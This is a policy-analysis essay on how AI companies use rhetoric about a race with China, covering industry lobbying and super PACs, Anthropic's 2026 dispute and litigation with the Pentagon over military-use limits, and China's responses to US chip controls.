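By April 2026 Build American AI was also paying social media influencers, as the journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed in WIRED. The campaign began with cheerful posts about American innovation, then turned to China. The marketing agency SM4 offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 for each video. Its brief asked for creators with "left-of-center" audiences and included sample scripts about China taking American jobs, according to the newsletter essay *The Influence Machine*. One script ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" Other suggested themes were data privacy and national security, according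 to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

The influencers did not tell viewers who was paying. The campaign is the nearest modern equivalent of du Pont's pseudonymous poison-gas stories, which also used a foreign threat to seek a favourable law at home. The secrecy suggests that the organisers thought disclosing the source would make the message less persuasive, but it does not show that they thought the message was false.

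Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the network's main fund had $31.5 million at the end of June, after sending $10 million to each of two affiliates. Yet by October 26 the network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. Bot Mutiny also relays The Intercept's finding that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

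Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". As a rival, it had reason to exaggerate, and Republicans did badly across the country that year for many reasons.

These campaigns cannot be attributed to AI developers as a whole. Brockman, who helped fund the effort to defeat people who wrote AI rules, is OpenAI's president, but much of the other money came from investors. Another backer, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir, which specializes in military AI. Anthropic, another leading developer, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First's side, which defends AI rules.

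### H. H. Mulliner and the naval scare of 1909

The British naval scare of 1909 offers an example of race rhetoric from a speaker who wanted weapons orders. H. H. Mulliner was the managing director of Coventry Ordnance Works, which three shipbuilding companies had set up to compete with Vickers and Armstrong in heavy naval guns and their mountings. The company had built a large and expensive factory but received few orders from the Admiralty.

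From 1906 Mulliner warned British officials that Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make guns and mountings for warships. Mountings took so long to build that they limited how fast a country could complete a battleship, so if Krupp could make more of them, Germany could build its fleet faster than its published programme suggested. Officials paid little attention at first, but in March 1909, as the government prepared its naval budget, ministers heard Mulliner's evidence in person.

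The government then told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the most powerful type of battleship, by the spring of 1912. The opposition gave even higher figures, and crowds took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". Britain had planned to build four dreadnoughts that year, with four more if necessary, and it ordered all eight. Germany had only nine in service by the spring of 1912.

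Mulliner's request, audience and timing suggest a commercial motive. He wanted the Admiralty to buy more of what his factory made, he took his warnings to the people who could order it, and ministers heard him just before they settled the budget. But he may also have been sincere, since Krupp really was expanding, German shipyards had started collecting materials early, and the Admiralty had worrying reports from its own sources. He was probably not the main cause of the scare.

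Mulliner did not profit much personally. The Admiralty came to regard him as a nuisance, and before the end of 1909 he had lost his position to Rear Admiral Reginald Bacon, who had recently been in charge of the navy's guns. The company then received orders. Mulliner told his side of the story in The Times, which is one reason critics of the arms trade knew so much about it.

Mulliner needed Britain to build more warships, which Germany was bound to notice, whereas Leading the Future can get what it wants if a state legislature drops a bill, without anyone building a weapon. The premise therefore marks a real difference between AI developers and arms makers, at least in what they ask for. The difference is smaller when developers ask for chip controls or bans on Chinese products, since those requests are aimed directly at the rival.

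### Whether deregulation would help win the race

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, sets aside whether the race is real and asks whether removing safety rules would help a country win it. Abiri's term for the belief that it would is the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think an extra month of speed matters more to national security than any risk that oversight could reduce, and they expect to deal with the dangers after winning.

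Abiri argues that this belief depends on three false promises. The first is that a faster country will gain a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, citing a measured performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The second is that deregulation speeds up innovation. Abiri cites research on environmental rules, which often finds that they have small effects on competitiveness and sometimes finds that they encourage new technology.

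Abiri disputes the remaining promise, that a country with fewer rules will be safer, and expects it to be more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons later, and eventually to AI systems that no one can control. Each government cuts its rules because it expects the other to do the same, and both end up less safe, which Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation".

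The argument about lasting leads is weaker than it looks. The eight-month American lead that the Commerce Department estimated in May 2026 may be worth a great deal if AI is improving quickly, particularly if the leading country can use its models to build better ones. Rapid spread is also a problem for Abiri's own case, because American rules on American models will give Americans only limited protection if dangerous abilities soon appear in models that anyone can download from abroad.

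How much a rule would reduce a country's lead depends on what the rule slows. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and requires two months of tests before any release. Its lead in public products falls to six months and stays there, because each new model comes out two months later than it otherwise would. Its lead in the laboratory need not fall if researchers work on the next model during the tests. A rule that slowed research itself by 10 percent would set the country back 2.4 months over two years, and the loss would keep growing.

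Executives who warn against regulation seldom make this distinction. Google told the White House that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks and too little to the harm misguided rules could do. Some rules may do such harm, but that does not show that a short safety test would endanger America's lead.

China has comparable rules of its own, which the calculation also leaves out. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require security assessments, algorithm registration and respect for "core socialist values". But Beijing dropped a stricter licensing requirement from its draft, which some scholars see as an attempt to help Chinese companies compete. The effect of an American rule on the race therefore depends on how the two countries' regulatory burdens compare.

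Abiri also says that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. The evidence for this is mostly that companies benefit from the argument and repeat it. That is a good reason to examine their claims carefully, but people can sincerely believe an argument they profit from.

### Sincere warnings and Anthropic's rules

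Some executives almost certainly believe what they say about China. At a congressional hearing on AI regulation in July 2023, long before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years. He also argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. Anthropic's later decision to give up several hundred million dollars in sales to Chinese-owned companies is further evidence that its concern is real.

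How a company behaves depends partly on whether its executives believe their warnings about China. Lobbyists who use China only as an excuse can drop the subject once a bill has failed. An executive who believes the warning will keep repeating it, and may support hostile policies that bring the company no profit, so a sincere executive could do more to worsen relations with China than a cynical one. But a sincere executive may also accept rules that a cynic would fight, if they seem likely to make the country safer.

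Anthropic has acted partly like such a believer. When the administration published its Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed the measures on infrastructure and government adoption but said strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers were still needed to secure America's lead. It had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, and it later supported a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

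Race rhetoric can be used to argue for regulation as well as against it. If powerful models are strategic assets, a government has good reason to find out what they can do and to make sure that no one steals them.

Critics see self-interest in calls for regulation too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture the regulatory process. A company with billions in revenue can afford safety tests and lawyers that a start-up cannot, so rules could protect it from smaller competitors. But OpenAI, Google and Meta could afford them at least as easily, and in March 2025 none of the three asked for mandatory tests. If such rules were an obvious way for large companies to make money, more of these companies would probably have wanted them.

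Anthropic's draft legislation gave its critics a stronger case. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might not be able to prove this until it was too late to prevent the catastrophe.

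The draft would also have overridden some state laws. OpenAI and Google had asked for that in March 2025, but Anthropic had not. Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The bill would have put some federal obligations on developers, unlike the ban the House passed in 2025. But if the final version replaces strong state laws with weak federal ones, Anthropic will have ended up closer to its competitors' position than its earlier support for rules suggested.

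## Military contracts, refusals and government pressure

The leading American AI developers want military work even though it brings in little of their revenue. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all signed contracts with the US Defense Department in 2025, and OpenAI and Google had already loosened their rules on military use. But when Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits on military use in early 2026, the government threatened far more of its revenue than the contract was worth. In this dispute the government was pressuring a company, whereas the merchants-of-death thesis describes companies that push governments to arm.

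### From Project Maven to the 2025 contracts

In 2017 the Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google was one of the contractors. When its employees learned of the work in 2018, several thousand signed a letter of protest and some resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract. A week later it pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, but left itself free to do other military work, such as cybersecurity. In October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because the work might conflict with this pledge and partly because it lacked some of the required government certifications.

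Google's managers wanted the Maven contract, but its employees made them give it up. AI researchers could easily find other jobs, so the risk of losing them probably mattered more to Google than a small contract did. The project continued without Google, and Palantir became one of its main contractors.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones.

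In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge limiting AI work on weapons and surveillance. In the announcement, two senior executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. They used race rhetoric to support military work, which counts against the premise that such rhetoric is mainly about regulation.

Both companies seem to have changed their rules because they wanted the government's business. Neither was under a public threat from the government at the time. The department signed contracts with four developers in the summer of 2025, which gave it several potential suppliers of similar models and strengthened its position when it had a dispute with one of them.

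### Why developers want small contracts

If a contract brings in about 1 percent of a company's revenue, the company must have other reasons to want it, one of which is the government's goodwill. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1, days after OpenAI made federal agencies a similar offer. Some agencies might pay the full price later, but goodwill matters too because the same government decides whether to override state AI laws, who may buy advanced chips and how fast a data centre gets its power line. The exposure formula counts goodwill under avoided regulation and state aid, so a contract can be worth much more to a developer than its price.

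Security clearances are another reason for AI developers to enter the military market early. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A competitor that waits until military demand is large may have to wait about as long for approval while other companies' models are already in use. Google's experience in 2018 showed that missing certifications can keep even a very large company out of a competition. The rapid growth of Palantir and Anduril suggests that entering early is worthwhile.

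Some executives also want to help the armed forces of democracies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that AI can undermine democratic values in "a narrow set of cases", and the company allowed a wide range of military uses outside those cases. An executive who expects a rival to accept military work may also conclude that by refusing it, the company would lose money and influence without changing what the military can do. Arms makers can use the same argument to defend selling almost any weapon.

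### The two limits that Anthropic kept

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Defense Department to use it for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited only a few uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding that it should.

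These limits existed only in the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the contract's terms.

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

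Amodei explained his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not been written to address. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about what current models could do, so Anthropic might withdraw it as they improved. Better models would be less likely to settle his objection to surveillance, which was about gaps in the law.

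The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarises the department's answer, which was that the department, not a private company, had to decide which functions were safe for its AI tools. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon but cannot remove a supplier's chief executive. Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. By then the main question was what the government could do to a company that declined to sell on the government's terms.

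Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

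The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. On February 26, Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The designation and the threat to civilian revenue

On February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it most. Hegseth then announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company.

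Congress passed the law behind this designation to protect military computer systems from sabotage by adversaries. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the court record, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation and was still the only one in September 2026.

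Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have destroyed Anthropic's civilian business. Amazon and Google, which both hold military contracts, supply Anthropic with computing power and, together with other partners, handle nearly half of its sales. A company that sells to nearly every industry will have many customers and suppliers that also work for the military, so a government can threaten much of its civilian revenue by putting pressure on them.

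The formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower. The next day, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected. The government later took a similar view in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

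Even so, the announcements worried civilian customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with doubts about doing business with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. Civilian agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped using Claude.

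Anthropic told the court that if the full set of measures stood, it could lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. The Pentagon contract could have brought in at most $100 million a year. Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times that maximum.

Anthropic had reason to give the court a high estimate and to reassure its customers. But both statements can be true, because the estimate was based on the broad ban that Hegseth had announced, while Amodei was describing the narrower letter.

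### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic filed challenges in two courts on March 9. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Defense Department had made two designations under different laws, which had to be challenged in different courts. The table sets out the two cases.

| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
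| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The separate designation under the 2018 law |
| Early ruling | March 26: court blocked the measures | April 8: court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: measures unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
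| What remained open | Government's appeal against the March ruling, as of October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, as of November 20 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The department had argued that Anthropic might disable or secretly alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that the company could not access a model once the department had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, which it based largely on the company's statements to the press.

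The department's conduct made its fears hard to believe. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract wording, "I think we are very close here." Officials are unlikely to have tried to finish a contract with a company they seriously suspected of planning sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit gave much more weight to the department's judgement. In April it compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges' interference in how the military obtained AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*,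 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

The difference in the laws explains only part of the disagreement. The California court considered a ban that covered the whole government and extended to contractors' private business, while the D.C. Circuit considered an exclusion from the department's own supply chain. But both courts ruled on free speech and fair process and reached opposite conclusions.

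Anthropic's litigation continues in the D.C. Circuit, where the company asked all the active judges on October 13 to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Only the district court's docket in California is closed, though some accounts say that the litigation is over. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, for example, lists the case as terminated on August 27.

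The court had not decided on that request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the September ruling may not be final.

For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those that contractors run for it. The California judgment bars the government from enforcing the wider measures, so other agencies may buy Claude and military contractors may use it in their unrelated business. Anthropic is no longer a direct military supplier, but it has kept nearly all of the civilian market that the government had threatened.

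### The companies that took the work

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems a few days earlier. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI's owner, SpaceX. These agreements covered its classified networks.

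By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The department announced that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", and Hegseth wrote that it had thrown Anthropic out "forever".

OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, although it allowed all lawful uses. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called these protections "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic, so his view needs some caution. But the protections are awkward for the department even if he was wrong, because strong protections would mean it had punished Anthropic for asking for something it was willing to give OpenAI. If they were weak, the department had found a supplier that would accept what Anthropic had refused.

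On the day Anthropic sued, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting it. Microsoft and several technology trade associations also filed briefs in its support. The employees' brief was much less effective than the Google protest of 2018. It did not stop either company from signing agreements with the department, perhaps because the department now had several suppliers and each company knew that another would replace it if it refused.

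### Who had power over whom

Anthropic could refuse because its civilian customers paid for almost everything it did. Lockheed Martin, which earns nearly all of its revenue from arms, could not defy the Pentagon for long. It could not easily turn to foreign customers instead, because it needs the American government's permission to export weapons. H. H. Mulliner, whose company also depended on a single customer, lost his position after annoying the Admiralty, whereas Amodei kept his job after publicly criticising the Pentagon, and his company's revenue continued to grow.

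Anthropic's strength came partly from its revenue and partly from the government's demand for its technology. In April 2026 Anthropic gave some agencies access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. News reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. That month Amodei also talked with senior White House officials about working together. The government was seeking Anthropic's help with national security while still telling two courts that the company was a national security threat.

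But arms makers have power that AI developers lack, because arms makers are very hard to replace. The Pentagon moved most of its AI work to other models in less than four months. It would need many years to replace the builder of its submarines or main fighter aircraft, so it has to keep those companies in business even when it is angry with them. Civilian revenue lets an AI developer give up a military contract, but it does not make the military depend on that developer.

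The same civilian revenue also gave the government more to threaten. It could act through federal agencies, contractors and, as its June 2026 export order showed, control over foreign sales. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could cost it revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

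The California court blocked the measures within a month, so Anthropic's growth in 2026 does not show that it could have survived the full ban. By July the government's lawyer had told the judge that the ban on contractors' other dealings was "no longer in case", as Lawfare reported from the hearing. Anthropic's independence depended on the courts as well as its customers. A developer in a country with weaker courts, such as China, could earn just as much from civilian customers and still be unable to refuse its government.

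The dispute reverses the direction of influence in the merchants-of-death thesis. In the Nye Committee's account, munitions makers lobbied officials to buy more than they otherwise would, whereas here officials demanded fewer limits on a product and the seller resisted. This fits better with Engelbrecht and Hanighen's view that the war system created the arms industry, since the pressure began with the state's military demands on a company that had grown by serving civilians.

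The companies chose to enter the military market, and the government then used its position as the buyer to set the terms. OpenAI and Google loosened their rules before anyone threatened them publicly, and OpenAI asked for paid security work in March 2025. The Anthropic dispute alone does not show that the state always leads, because Trump and Hegseth treated the company as a political opponent as well as a difficult supplier. Another administration might have bought a different model instead.

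The government did not make Anthropic change its position, but it may have made other companies less willing to take a similar one. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared the same treatment, and that contractors had already cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships. A developer that watched Anthropic lose its military work and spend months in court protecting the rest of its business has good reason to accept "all lawful uses" without a public argument. The military can then obtain AI with few contractual limits, even if many developers wanted to keep more of them.

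## How race rhetoric meant for home reaches a rival government

Race rhetoric can raise tension between states even when the speaker only wants to change a law at home. It could do so by three routes:

- The rival government takes the rhetoric as a statement of what the speaker's country intends.
- Officials at home adopt the rhetoric and act on it, and the rival responds to what they do.
- The speakers come to believe the rhetoric, or to depend on it, and find it hard to back down.

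The route through officials has the most evidence. American officials adopted the idea of a race with China and restricted China's access to chips, and Beijing responded. It is much less clear that company lobbying caused those restrictions, because the US government had its own reasons to worry about Chinese AI.

### Two warnings about the race story

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to work together.

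Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He wrote about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual tasks. In the strong version of the race story, the first country to build AGI uses it to speed up its AI research, pulls further ahead and gains lasting power over its rivals.

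Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race story began as a fiction and largely remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his view that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. He added that many people who promote the story stand to gain from it through investment or lighter regulation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". He called the fiction dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling.

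### How far China is racing

Chinese state plans support part of this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the government's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI. On AGI, the five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, as a state-led attempt to build AGI would require.

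Transformer's article is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its author later wrote a paper on the subject with him. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke also made the case in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), writing that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon.

Other evidence suggests China is competing hard. Its 2017 national plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's primary objective. Amadori and colleagues also cite a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI and robotics.

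American companies are spending far more than that. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for this year at $650 billion. Even if the Chinese money were all spent in one year, it would be about a fifth of that. China's lower spending does not prove that it lacks ambition, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

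Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China was "running several different AI races", and has described Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in machines. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Chan wants the United States to respond, including with export controls. The word "fiction" therefore fits the claim that Beijing is rushing to build AGI and dominate the world, but not the broader claim that the two countries are competing in AI.

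American speakers often fail to separate these claims. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, recent Chinese models came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. That is good evidence of commercial competition, but weak evidence about whether Beijing wants to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

China's position could also change. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not appear to be racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but they were judging by what it said and did in public. Much of the evidence that Chinese advisers doubted AGI was near comes from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

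### What Chinese officials and developers say

Chinese leaders mostly talk about cooperating on AI and keeping it under control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced a plan that called for "global solidarity" in making AI safe and controllable. President Xi Jinping said in September 2026 that AI should stay "under human control". This language also serves China's interests, because China needs foreign chips, and other governments have more reason to cut off its supply if they see AI as a contest rather than a shared project.

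Little public evidence suggests that Chinese developers use fear of the United States to resist regulation at home. Ó hÉigeartaigh found that almost all the speakers who promoted the stronger versions of the race story were Western. IT Brief UK quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us", and blaming American bans on advanced chips. But he was describing a shortage and was not asking for lighter Chinese rules.

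The lack of public campaigns is weak evidence, though, because Chinese companies have no competitive elections to spend money on and can lobby officials in private. For example, they may have argued that the licensing requirement Beijing dropped from its 2023 AI rules would help the Americans.

### Rhetoric as a statement of intent

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a data company with Pentagon contracts, and had attended Trump's inauguration the day before. He was addressing the president, but Chinese diplomats could read the advertisement too.

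American AI companies' closeness to the government makes it hard for an analyst in Beijing to tell whether their race rhetoric reflects their own intentions or the government's. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Several of Trump's AI officials came from technology investment firms.

The analyst would then want to compare the rhetoric with what the United States can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. After the naval scare of 1909, Britain could eventually check the forecasts by counting Germany's dreadnoughts, but China has no similar way to check the abilities of a model that an American company has not released. A cautious government may therefore give more weight to what Americans say they intend, and prepare for the worst.

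Some statements would alarm Beijing even if it understood them perfectly. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a strategy in which democracies would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became more democratic, or else face a military with superior AI.

There is little direct evidence of how Beijing reacts to what companies say. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opened with the claim that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

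This was one person's remark about a government document, but it suggests that American rhetoric can weaken the people in China who favour restraint. It also suggests that a race slogan matters more in Beijing once the US government has adopted it.

Beijing also has reasons to discount the rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200, which a government racing consistently would not do. A Chinese adviser who doubts that AGI is near also has little reason to panic when an American executive promises to build it first.

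### Officials who adopt the race story

Politicians of both parties now describe AI as a race with China. Abiri quotes a House Republican saying "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". At the May 2025 Senate hearing, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said, "we want to win against China". Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in his foreword to the Action Plan, quoted in Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*.

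The path from rhetoric to policy is easiest to follow with chips. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

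WIRED traced much of the work behind these controls to a small group, according to Transformer. The group included someone who had worked for Schmidt's commission and Tarun Chhabra, who later became Anthropic's head of national security. Staying ahead of China in AGI was reportedly part of the motive, according to The Wire China. Axios reporters who spoke privately with senior Biden officials got the impression that the officials cared more about beating China than about anything else in AI.

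Once a government acts, its rival no longer has to guess what the rhetoric means. DeepSeek faces the same chip shortage whether the US officials who caused it feared AGI, wanted to protect American companies or hoped to win votes. The United States also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and Chinese institutions were not part of the international network of AI safety institutes. Both made it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

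Beijing responded by trying to depend less on the United States. In a 2024 resolution that Xi helped draft, the Communist Party set out to overcome China's "technological chokepoints". When Washington later allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, Beijing restricted imports of it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw "a paucity of orders" while China built its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. Chinese authorities have also reportedly warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States, where they might be detained or pressed for secrets.

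These responses could make the race story come true. A country that builds its own chips and keeps its scientists at home looks more like a competitor in a race, which gives American officials a reason to add restrictions. China probably wanted its own advanced chip industry anyway, but the controls made the need more urgent. So far each side has restricted the other, which is the mildest form of escalation, and Beijing's known responses have been mostly economic.

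### Whether speakers can back down

People who repeat a claim for years may come to believe it. Transformer reports that many of the most influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington now assume that there is a race. They may also come to depend on the claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He may have been sincere, but his investors' returns now depend on part of his forecast coming true.

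Politicians who question the AI race can face political attacks. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded, said that politicians like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Other politicians who want joint rules with China have reason to expect similar attacks.

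However, executives have changed their positions easily. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government, and two years later he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors. OpenAI moved in the other direction. It proposed banning some Chinese models, then a year later, in May 2026, suggested that China could join a global system for governing AI.

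Bessent changed course even faster. After the Sanders panel, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Within about a week, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them. He used race rhetoric to justify the talks. In May, according to Axios, he said that the two governments would set up a safety protocol, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead.

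### Whether governments needed persuading

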